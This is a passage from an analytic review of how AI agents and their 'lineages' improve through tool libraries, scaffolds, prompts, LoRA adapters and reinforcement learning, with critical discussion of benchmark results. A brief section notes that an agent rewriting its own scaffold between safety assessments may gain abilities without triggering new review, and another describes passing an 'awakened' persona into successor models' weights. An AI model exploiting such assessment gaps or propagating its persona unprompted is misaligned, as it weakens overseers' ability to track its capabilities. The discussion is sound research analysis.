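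Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the computer game Minecraft, is the best-known early example of an agent that builds a tool library. It used GPT-4, whose weights stayed fixed, to write short programs for tasks in the game. It tested the programs and added the ones that worked to a library, each with a description. For a new task, it searched the library for programs with relevant descriptions and could combine them into larger ones.

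Current agents often store skills as folders, each with instructions in a SKILL.md file and sometimes code as well. *SkillsBench* (2026) tests how much such skills help. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, the benchmark has 86 tasks in 11 areas, including healthcare, finance and manufacturing. Agents attempt the tasks with no skills, with skills that people wrote and checked, or with skills that the agents wrote themselves. When agents write their own, one session reads the task and writes the skills, and a new session then attempts the task with those skills but without the reasoning behind them.

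Human-written skills raised success by 18.2 to 24.8 points in the three agent set-ups that *SkillsBench* examined in detail, while self-written skills lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with having none. *SoK* also reports a drop for self-written skills, but of only 1.3 points on average, apparently from a different edition of the results.

A likely reason is that people can put knowledge into a skill that the model lacks or wouldn't otherwise use, while a skill the model writes contains only what it could have produced anyway. Writing the skill first may also commit the agent to a poor plan. Human-written skills can do harm too. *SoK* reports that success fell on 16 of 84 tasks when agents had them, by as much as 39.3 points. These drops occurred where the model already did well and the skill gave it conflicting advice.

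These results provide little evidence about libraries that keep only what has proved useful. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that agents in *SkillsBench* write their skills after seeing the task and use them immediately. Voyager, by contrast, kept only programs that had worked. DarwinX also tested its changes before keeping them, but it selected Monet's seven skills together with other edits, so the skills' separate effects are unknown. As with instruction files, whether a library helps may depend largely on keeping only what passes a test.

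Finding the right skill gets harder as the library grows. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made the tasks in *SkillsBench* progressively more realistic. At first, agents received the right human-written skills with instructions to load them all. Then they had to decide which to load, and later they also had to pick out the right skills from irrelevant ones. Performance dropped substantially over these three stages, although the right skills were available throughout. In the hardest versions, agents had to search a collection of 34,000 skills. The model Kimi loaded skills far more often than other models but performed no better. A lineage that only adds to its library could therefore stop benefiting from good tools it still has.

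### Replacing the base model

Inherited code would be more useful if it still helped after a provider replaced the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested this by running the initial and best evolved DGM agents on models other than the one that had solved the benchmark tasks during evolution. One of these models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written the Polyglot agent's edits, so it was not entirely new to that agent.

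| Benchmark and original model | New model | Initial agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The paper concludes that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the gain on Polyglot is about three of 225 exercises.

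The difference may depend on what the inherited code repairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet should be a stronger model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet it did no better in the initial agent on SWE-bench, so the crude file tool probably limited both. On Polyglot, both Claude models did more than twice as well as o3-mini in the initial agent, which suggests that o3-mini had some particular difficulty. Code that removed this difficulty would do little for a model that didn't have it. This explanation also fits another DGM result, in which the scaffold evolved on SWE-bench with Claude scored 28.9% on Polyglot, apparently with o3-mini, close to the 30.7% from the scaffold evolved on Polyglot itself.

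Later transfer tests are harder to interpret. An HGM agent evolved with GPT-5-mini matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite when it ran on GPT-5, but that result doesn't show how much of the performance came from the code rather than the stronger model. Zhang, Dai and colleagues took the scaffold they had evolved with GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench and ran it with Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified. It scored 84.2%, compared with 80.8% for a scaffold made for that kind of task. They didn't run the original Monet on that benchmark, so the effect of the evolved changes is unknown.

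Ren, Rong and colleagues swapped scaffolds between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Plus. The scaffolds that transferred best were mostly those from ELITE, which evolves scaffolds without selecting on benchmark results. Of the scaffolds evolved on DeepSeek, ELITE's gave Qwen its highest scores on all three benchmarks. Of those evolved on Qwen, ELITE's ranked first or second on each benchmark when DeepSeek used them.

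## Low-rank fine-tunes

A low-rank fine-tune changes a model's calculation by adding a small trained correction to its weights. The method is usually called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Prompts, memory files and control code leave the calculation the same and change only the model's input or what happens to its output.

### The construction

A language model stores most of its weights in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W frozen and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the model computes with

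W′ = W + BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. For an input x, the result is Wx + B(Ax), so A condenses the input to r numbers and B turns these into an adjustment to the output. At rank 16, the adjustment can depend on only 16 combinations of the numbers in x, and training determines which ones. B normally starts at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until training changes B.

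A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A and B contain 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the full matrix. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a rank-1 adapter for all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B contains about 3 million numbers. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up 6 MB, compared with 16 GB for the model. The adapter is still over a hundred times larger than the 50 KB that eggsyntax estimated for an agent's own text files.

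### A borderline channel

An adapter leaves the base model's stored weights fixed but changes the weights the agent effectively runs on, so a limit on what prompts and code can do does not necessarily apply to adapters. For example, an adapter changes the matrices an attention head uses to compute its scores, so it can make the head favour different words, which no prefix can do within a layer.

Only the rank limits such changes. At rank 4,096, BA can be any 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so W + BA can be too. An adapter of that size could turn the base model into any other model of the same design, and only the weights stored on disk would remain fixed. At rank 1 or 16, the possible changes are far more restricted, but they still change the model.

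An adapter fits only the base model it was trained on, because it is a correction to that model's weights. Another model has different weights, and its matrices may also be different sizes. *ORAL* (2025) partly gets around this with a separate network that generates adapters for new versions of a base model with the same architecture. Its adapters improved on the unadapted models by up to 30% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. But an agent would need that network as well as its adapter, and it would still be tied to one architecture. Prompts transfer much more easily, as GEPA's did from Qwen to GPT-4.1 mini.

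A lineage could also pass on the training examples and train a new adapter on them whenever the base model changes. This resembles what Hintze calls "copy and fine-tune", in which the offspring inherits the weights and a collection of texts, and variation comes from changes to the texts. Hintze discusses this mode of reproduction but didn't test it.

### Storing facts and sharpening skills

Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at ranks from 1 to 512, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. In supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, high-rank adapters learned as quickly as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first, then learned more slowly after a point that depended on the rank. Adapters also worked better on the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's parameters, than on the attention matrices alone, even when both versions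 had about 250 million trained parameters.

These results refine an earlier finding from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024), which Thinking Machines cites as evidence that LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning on very large datasets. The paper also found that low-rank changes preserve more of what the base model already knew.

Thinking Machines also cites an estimate that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter after long training. By that estimate, even the 6 MB adapter could hold 6 million bits. Ordinary text contains roughly 1 bit per token that a language model can't predict, so the adapter could memorise about six million tokens, far more than most agents' notes. A memory file is still usually a better place for a fact, because it is easier to correct. Anyone can fix a date format in MEMORY.md by editing one line, but fixing it in an adapter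 takes more training, and nobody can read the adapter to check the correction.

Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity. In the form relevant here, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Each check supplies about one bit of information, however long the attempt. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter has about ten times that many parameters. As expected, rank-1 adapters performed as well as full fine-tuning.

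A one-bit reward per attempt can be enough to choose among things the model already tries, but it teaches facts poorly. Suppose an agent needs to learn a ten-digit account number. A random guess has a one in ten billion chance of being right. Until the agent guesses correctly, there is no success to reward, whereas a supervised example contains the number.

### Reasoning gains from 13 numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small an adapter can be. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds the correction from fixed matrices, some derived from W and others random. It trains only a few numbers that determine how to combine these matrices, and many of the model's weight matrices can share those numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics problems.

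| Trained numbers | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87%. In a separate experiment on GSM8K, the model reached 91% when 13 parameters were trained by reinforcement learning, but only 83% when 13 were trained on worked answers. It's unclear how much either method changed the score, because the paper gives the starting score as 76% in its text and 88.2% in its results table.

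Thirteen numbers at two bytes each hold 208 bits, far too few to describe how to solve competition problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mostly changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. If so, a good prompt might produce some of the same gain.

The result may depend partly on the model. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and with fewer than five they barely improved. Qwen's original training may have included similar problems, which would give a tiny adapter more existing ability to build on. All the tests were in mathematics.

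### Does reinforcement learning widen coverage?

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that a model already has, it should make the model more reliable without making new problems solvable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six mathematics benchmarks, and also tested programming and mathematics problems with pictures. Both versions of a model got the same prompt, without solved examples, and up to hundreds of attempts at each problem.

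The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than the trained model at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

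An example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose a base model attempts a hundred problems. On each attempt, it has a 0.1 probability of solving each of 50 problems, a 0.02 probability of solving each of another 20, and no chance of solving the other 30. Training raises the first probability to 0.9 and reduces the second to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
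| 1 | 5.4 | 45.0 |
| 20 | 50.6 | 50.0 |
| 256 | 69.9 | 50.0 |

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score over many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The programming results agreed with the mathematics results, and passing a full set of program tests by guessing is very hard.

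They also found that the trained model's solutions were among those the base model was most likely to write, which suggests that training made existing solutions more likely rather than adding new ones. This result comes from only two problems, so it is weaker evidence than the curves. Raising the randomness of the trained model's output to match the base model's didn't close the gap either.

Training on another model's solutions, by contrast, can widen coverage when those solutions contain something new to the model being trained. A version of Qwen trained on reasoning from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

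The main mathematics models in this study were fully fine-tuned. Full fine-tuning can produce any effective weights that an adapter can, so adapters should not be expected to widen coverage where full fine-tuning fails to. They might lose less coverage if they preserve more of the base model.

### Why rare solutions disappear, and how new ones appear

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why standard training has trouble with unsolved problems. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0. The method then calculates

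advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny constant. A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

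In the example with a hundred problems, if the model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, all eight attempts in a group fail about 85% of the time. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the weights, which can eliminate the rare successes. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that most of its improved training method's advantage came from preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model solved only occasionally. The experiments covered one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

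Total coverage could fall even if training makes some problems newly solvable, because the model may lose the ability to solve a larger number of others. To check for this, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during standard training, both among problems like the training set and on a separate benchmark. The base model may have been able to solve some of these occasionally and failed them all 256 times by chance. But when the researchers trained only on problems the model had apparently failed in all eight training attempts, its total coverage at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. That rise is harder to explain by chance successes on retested problems.

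*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how training on solvable problems could make others solvable in practice, by making the model more reliable at steps it can already do. If a solution takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it solves the problem less than once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises that to 95% per step, the model solves the problem about 13% of the time, and 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success.

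The distinction between reliability and coverage therefore depends on the length of the task. Greater reliability on single steps can increase coverage on jobs that need many steps, which are the jobs agents usually do. It doesn't help if there is a step the model never gets right.

Cai and colleagues widened coverage more directly. They sampled 256 attempts at each problem to find those that a model rarely or never solved, and had a teacher write worked solutions for a few of them. They trained the model on these solutions and then continued with standard reinforcement learning. Each of three rounds used only about 20 worked solutions. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. Standard reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the worked solutions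 came from outside the model, the result doesn't show what a lineage could learn from its own attempts.

Studies of models' internal activity are also divided. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changes which outputs a model produces but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) finds that training mostly strengthened existing features (patterns of activity with a recognisable role), but it also identifies 13 that seemed to emerge during training. The scores of these 13 were indistinguishable from zero at first, so they may have been absent or just too weak to detect.

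Yue and colleagues seem to be right that standard training usually makes the models they tested much more reliable, with little or no net gain in coverage. The later experiments make it hard to maintain that reinforcement learning can't add anything. It is still unclear how much it can add without a teacher, over longer training, and on tasks where the model interacts with an environment. Yue and colleagues suggested longer training and interactive tasks as possible ways past the limit.

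### Passing a persona into the weights

Fine-tuning can also transfer a character. In April 2026, researchers tested this with an "awakened" persona from Reddit, a long system prompt that tells a model to treat itself as a being that is becoming something. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations so that it readily adopted the persona. They then gave this model the persona prompt and had it discuss with Claude Sonnet 4.5 what a successor should preserve.

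Claude turned the discussion into a specification with topics, behaviours, vocabulary and things to avoid. It also wrote the users' side of 50 new conversations, and the persona wrote the replies. The researchers fine-tuned both an unmodified GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B on these conversations. The lineage therefore passed to Llama, a different base model, through its training data and not through a copied adapter.

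One test measured what the weights carried without the prompt. Each model rated seven descriptions of its identity from −2 to +2, and its score was the rating for the awakened persona minus the average of the other six. The original GPT-4o scored −1.08, the version trained on 224 conversations scored +0.88, and its offspring scored +1.38. Llama's score changed much less, from +0.25 to +0.42. Each score comes from only four trials, so the change in Llama could easily be noise.

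In the other test, the first fine-tuned GPT-4o, with the persona prompt, was shown two replies to each of 50 questions, one its own and one from another model, and picked the one it took to be its own. A score near 50% means it couldn't tell them apart.

| Source of the other reply | Judge picked its own reply |
|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | 52% |
| GPT-4o offspring, with the persona prompt | 58% |
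| GPT-4o offspring, without the prompt | 98% |
| Original GPT-4o, with the persona prompt | 22% |
| Fine-tuned Llama, with the persona prompt | 52% |

The offspring passed for the original when it had the prompt, but almost never without it. Fine-tuning had inclined the weights towards the persona, but the prompt still supplied most of its recognisable manner. The 22% is harder to interpret, because the judge could evidently tell the original GPT-4o's replies from its own but usually labelled the original's replies as its own.

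With only 50 questions, the 58% is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 72%, so the judge may have been able to recognise the offspring slightly better than chance. Its choices also depended on the wording of the question, and with an earlier version it chose the Llama replies 74% of the time, apparently because they exaggerated the persona. There was no comparison with an untrained Llama using the same prompt, so the 52% can't be used to determine how much the training contributed. Neither test measured whether the offspring was any better at a task.

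The Llama training was probably low-rank, because it used Tinker, a Thinking Machines training service that Kellogg (2025) describes in *Bluesky Thread* as an interface for LoRA training. It is unclear from the description of the experiment whether the GPT-4o training was also low-rank, so GPT-4o's stronger results may not show what an adapter can store.

### Evolving adapters on a frozen base

Since adapters are small and interchangeable on one base model, storing a population of them takes much less memory than storing a population of full models. *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) trained eight rank-32 adapters on a frozen Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Four acted as teachers that wrote programming problems, and four as students that tried to solve them. A program checked the answers. Students earned rewards for correct solutions. A teacher's reward rose as its student failed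 more often, but was zero if the student never succeeded, which discouraged impossible problems.

Reinforcement learning updated all the adapters at every step. Every ten steps, the system also replaced the weakest quarter of each group with altered copies or combinations of the strongest. One mutation added random noise to about a third of an adapter's parts. Another deleted some of the independent components that make up BA, and the child then had to relearn what they did. A crossover could take each part from either parent, or fill the available rank with one parent's strongest components and some of the other's.

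The altered adapters recovered to their parents' level within about 10 to 20 training steps. When two parents had trained on different kinds of programming task, their crossover child kept its performance on both. But the researchers had discarded mutation and crossover methods that failed the recovery test, so the result doesn't show how well an arbitrary change to an adapter would work.

The baseline was a single adapter that wrote and solved its own problems. It soon settled on very easy ones, such as writing a program that multiplies a number by three, while the teachers' problems grew more complex. With one attempt per task, the population averaged 27.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition programming problems, compared with 17.3% for the single adapter. On seven mathematics benchmarks, it averaged 38.2% compared with 34.1%, although no adapter had trained directly on mathematics.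 Each adapter in the population used as much computation as the single adapter, so the population used several times as much in total.

Selection and mutation probably explain only part of the gain. One teacher and one student, with no population to select from, beat the single adapter on most benchmarks, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues attribute the gain primarily to separating the two roles. They also write that "new behaviour still comes from policy-gradient updates", meaning reinforcement learning, while the evolutionary steps rearrange what the adapters have already learned. Their main results count only single attempts, so they don't show whether the population can solve problems that the base model never could.

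*Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures* (2026) found no benefit from evolution in a different design, where many adapters work together in one model and a router picks a few of them for each token. Mutated copies of the best adapters replace the worst, and a neighbouring adapter absorbs part of each replaced adapter's weights. The paper limits its negative conclusion to the set-up it tested, which used a base model of only about 150 million parameters. A model that small may have few abilities for an adapter to bring out.

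## Whether fixed weights set a ceiling

Prompts, memory files, control code and tool libraries have all raised the scores of agents whose weights stayed fixed. eggsyntax expects these gains to stop at a limit set by the model. (Adapters are a separate case because they change the model's computation.) In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue explicitly for this limit, which makes the assumptions behind it easier to see.

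### The argument

The four-step argument concerns an agent that revises a piece of work, such as a computer program, over many rounds and can rewrite its own scaffold between rounds.

1. Quality has a maximum. Each draft z has a quality V(z) between 0 and 1.
2. Each round t raises the expected quality by at least some positive amount ηₜ.
3. The weights θ have a best reachable quality, V*(θ), and no draft exceeds it, whatever scaffold the model builds for itself.
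4. The gains therefore add up to no more than the room left at the start:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ V*(θ) − V(z₀).

The gains must eventually shrink towards zero, because an endless series of positive numbers can have a finite sum only if the numbers approach zero. If an agent starts at 0.60 and its best reachable quality is 0.90, at most 30 rounds can each gain 0.01 or more. We can't tell from this when those rounds will come. The agent could make tiny gains for fifty rounds and then improve by 0.2 in one.

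The last step is simple algebra, which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues verified with Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean can't verify that the weights have a best reachable quality. The researchers state this as an assumption and note that nobody has measured it.

If quality can't exceed 1, an agent's quality must have some upper limit, even if that limit is 1, so part of the assumption is true automatically. The assumption matters only if V*(θ) is below 1 and stays there whatever the agent does to its files. The same algebra applies to an agent that retrains its weights, because its gains on a test with a top score must shrink too. Shrinking gains alone therefore don't show that the weights are the cause.

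The ceiling applies only to scaffolds the model can build for itself. If a person or a stronger model gives an agent a useful program, the agent may do more than its model could have achieved alone, and its copies would inherit the program.

### Widening what an agent can reach

Fixed weights don't imply steady progress towards the ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also assume that a rewritten scaffold can let an agent make changes it couldn't make before, and this hasn't been measured either.

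Their example is an agent that is repairing a program but can't tell whether its repairs work, because one of the tests sometimes fails even when the program is correct. The agent writes a small script that runs the test in isolation, which lets it check its repairs, and it reuses the script in every later round. The model is the same, but the agent can now do work that it couldn't do at the start. If it saves the script in its tool library, its copies can do that work from their first run.

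It is hard to tell when an agent has widened its reach. For example, writing a new test is ordinary reasoning about a program, but running it has much the same effect as acquiring a tool, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have no principled way to separate the two. They also point out that a growing scaffold doesn't guarantee continued progress, since each addition may help less than the one before.

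They conclude that an agent that rewrites its scaffold between safety assessments may gain abilities without triggering a new assessment. AI companies already test their models with good scaffolds, but they mostly schedule new assessments around training. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, calls for one when a model finishes a later stage of training. OpenAI's framework partly covers changes to scaffolds, because it includes agentic systems that substantially increase what AI can do.

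### Several copies together

According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, using more agents doesn't raise the ceiling. If a checker picks the best of several agents' drafts, the result can reach the best agent's ceiling but not exceed it.

This is weaker than it sounds, because they define an agent's ceiling as its best quality on any task, not its average over many tasks. Suppose one copy always solves the first 50 of 100 tasks but only those, and another always solves only the other 50. By their definition, the ceiling is 1 for each copy and for the pair, but with a checker the pair solves all 100 tasks. A population whose members have different files could therefore do more than any one of them.

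Without a checker, the copies might have to vote. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 runs that used two Claude models, three kinds of feedback and five random seeds. On 23 of 55 software tasks, a majority of the runs failed, and every round had at least one task that all 30 failed. These runs had much the same scaffold, so copies with very different notes and tools might share fewer failures.

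### An experiment nobody has run

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also measured how much agents gained from revising their work. They gave each agent four rounds on the 55 tasks and recorded the average increase in its best score so far. With Claude Sonnet, the increase was 0.156 after the second round, 0.068 after the third and 0.029 after the fourth. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033.

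The gains shrank, as the argument predicts, but they would probably have shrunk even without a ceiling, because tasks that an agent had already solved counted as zero gain in later rounds and the remaining tasks were harder. In 401 real programming sessions with AI assistance, the amount of code changed tended to fall from one saved version to the next. But 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools showed the same pattern, so a fixed language model isn't needed to explain it.

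They propose a better experiment that tests one fixed model with four scaffolds. The first has no tools, the second can run tests, and the third can also search the code. In the fourth, the agent can write new tools and keep them for later rounds. Each scaffold would attempt the same tasks and continue through every round, even after a success. The researchers would record the gain per round and coverage.

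If coverage levelled off at a higher value with each richer scaffold, that would support the claim that scaffolds widen what a fixed model can reach. If it levelled off at the same value with every scaffold, these particular scaffolds would have added nothing. The experiment would be a weaker test of whether fixed weights set a ceiling, because even if coverage stopped rising with the fourth scaffold, a fifth might raise it again.

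### Prompts that can compute anything

One objection to the ceiling comes from computability theory. In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (2024), Qiu, Xu and colleagues prove that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. The prompt contains a program in a simple code, which the transformer carries out step by step, writing the intermediate results as text. The transformer's weights stay fixed, like a computer's circuits, and the prompt determines which function it computes.

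The proof shows that such a transformer exists. Qiu and colleagues designed its weights for the purpose, so the result doesn't establish that GPT-5.4 or any other trained model can execute programs this dependably. Even a small error rate could prevent it. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 10,000 steps without an error only about once in 22,000 attempts. Petrov and colleagues also found in experiments that prefixes can fail to give a trained model a skill it lacks.

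The theorem adds little for an agent that can run code, because an ordinary computer can already execute any program in the agent's files. In principle, the right file could let an agent with very weak weights do any task that a program can do. But someone would still have to write that program, and the theorem provides no method for finding it. For example, a prompt that makes a model play perfect chess by spelling out a perfect chess program is no easier to find than the program itself.

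This is why Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues consider only scaffolds that the model can construct. The ceiling then depends on what the model can find.

### Searching with an outside checker

A language model with fixed weights can sometimes find things that nobody knew. *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known example, FunSearch. People write most of a program, leave one function open, and supply a checker that scores the program's output. FunSearch shows a language model, whose weights never change, some of the best versions of the function so far and asks for a new one. The checker runs the new version, and FunSearch adds it to a pool if it works.

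One problem was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with no three on a line. Each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and wraps around, so the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points. The largest set previously known had 496 points, and FunSearch found a program that constructs one with 512. The model couldn't have memorised the answer, because nobody had found it before. But the search typically took around a million samples.

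AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, applies a similar search to whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 that come from applying Strassen's 1969 method twice. Tests with parts of the system removed showed that both the search and the weights contributed. AlphaEvolve did worse when the model always started from the original program instead of building on improved versions, and when it used only the smaller of its two models.

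Such discoveries show that fixed weights can contribute to results far beyond what a few attempts would suggest, but not that the weights impose no limit. With unlimited attempts, though, the ceiling almost disappears. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so if the sampling routine doesn't exclude unlikely tokens, the model will eventually produce any text that fits in its output. With a perfect checker, even a poor model would eventually solve any task with a short written answer.

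The number of attempts a model needs to write a correct program depends on whether the checker can confirm parts of the program separately. Suppose a program has 200 tokens and the model has a one-half chance of getting each token right. It then writes the whole program correctly about once in 2²⁰⁰ attempts, or 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. If the checker can confirm the program in ten parts of 20 tokens each, each part takes about 2²⁰ attempts, or roughly a million, and the whole program takes about ten million.

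A more useful ceiling is therefore the best result that a given set of weights can reach with a given number of attempts and a given checker. This ceiling can rise without changing the weights, for example when someone replaces a checker that reports only success or failure with one that gives partial credit. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reports a record result for packing circles into a square after only about 150 samples. That system used several newer models on a different problem, so it can't be compared directly with FunSearch, but such a search can evidently succeed with few samples.

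FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for a program that solves one problem, whereas a lineage also has to improve the agent that will handle later tasks. The lineage could save a discovered program in its tool library, but most everyday work has no checker that can score a million attempts.

### Sixteen evolved scaffolds

Experiments on agents' own scaffolds have produced smaller gains. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested four ways of evolving scaffolds on GPT-5.4: AHE, A-Evolve, GEPA and HyperAgents. AHE makes one change at a time, based on detailed failure reports. A-Evolve keeps only changes that raise the score on separate validation tasks. HyperAgents can rewrite its own improvement procedure as well as the scaffold. Each method started once from mini-swe-agent, whose code it could edit, and once from Codex, where it could change only the prompts, skills and other parts outside the main program.

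They used 97 banking customer-service tasks and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. After evolution, the starting and final agents of each of the sixteen lineages attempted every task eight times. The table shows eight of these lineages.

| Tasks and scaffold | Method | Reliability | Coverage | Tasks gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, mini-swe-agent | AHE | 27.4% → 32.9% | 54.6% → 66.0% | 15 / 4 |
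| Banking, mini-swe-agent | HyperAgents | 27.4% → 32.6% | 54.6% → 57.7% | 13 / 10 |
| Banking, mini-swe-agent | A-Evolve | 27.4% → 26.3% | 54.6% → 55.7% | 7 / 6 |
| Banking, Codex | HyperAgents | 30.3% → 36.9% | 56.7% → 66.0% | 11 / 2 |
| Banking, Codex | GEPA | 30.3% → 29.5% | 56.7% → 53.6% | 6 / 9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, mini-swe-agent | AHE | 65.9% → 70.2% | 86.5% → 87.6% | 4 / 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Codex | HyperAgents | 69.9% → 72.6% | 89.9% → 86.5% | 2 / 5 |
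| Terminal-Bench 2, Codex | A-Evolve | 69.9% → 68.0% | 89.9% → 87.6% | 1 / 3 |

Reliability rose in eleven of the sixteen lineages and coverage in ten. Eight improved on both measures and three got worse on both. In every lineage, the final agent solved at least one task that its starting agent had failed in all eight attempts, and failed at least one that the starting agent had solved.

Chance would produce some of this turnover even if nothing had changed. An agent that solves a task one time in ten will solve it at least once in eight attempts 57% of the time. With ten such tasks, a second set of eight attempts by the same agent would show about two or three gains and as many losses. Wang, Wang and colleagues also ran only one lineage for each combination of method, scaffold and task set. On the banking tasks, some changes in average score were positive in one half of the attempts and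 negative in the other.

Some changes were too large to explain this way. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to recover data from a damaged database. The starting Codex agent failed all eight times, and in the attempt the researchers examined, it lost the original log file while inspecting it. The agent evolved with GEPA made a copy before the repair and succeeded seven times out of eight. A change in procedure thus let GPT-5.4 usually solve a task that had looked impossible for it in that scaffold.

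The losses also affect how we should estimate a ceiling. The mini-swe-agent evolved with HyperAgents solved 56 banking tasks at least once, and its starting agent solved 53. Together, they solved 66. Some of the additional tasks come from having sixteen attempts instead of eight, but the best agent in a lineage may not solve every task that the lineage could.

Gains carried over unevenly to new tasks. On tasks not used during evolution, reliability rose in ten of the sixteen lineages. On another customer-service benchmark, seven of the eight agents evolved on banking had lower coverage than their starting agents. On a set of longer programming tasks, seven of the eight agents evolved on Terminal-Bench had higher coverage, although all four that used mini-swe-agent became less reliable.

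None of the sixteen lineages had reached the limit of what GPT-5.4 could do. Wang, Wang and colleagues revised A-Evolve and ran it again from the same starting agents. The revised method reached higher reliability than all four earlier methods in every setting, with 34.0% and 38.1% on banking and 71.8% and 73.5% on Terminal-Bench. They had designed the revisions after analysing the lineages' results on these same benchmarks, so the advantage may not be as large on others.

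### Plain repeated sampling at equal cost

An evolved scaffold may score higher simply because evolution made many attempts at the test tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checked this by giving simpler methods the same number of attempts. The experiments used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the same 89 tasks, with five attempts per task. When the agent couldn't see the test results, the model had to choose one of its five independent attempts, while methods that revise kept their last result. When the agent could see them, a task counted as solved if any attempt passed.

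| Method | No test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
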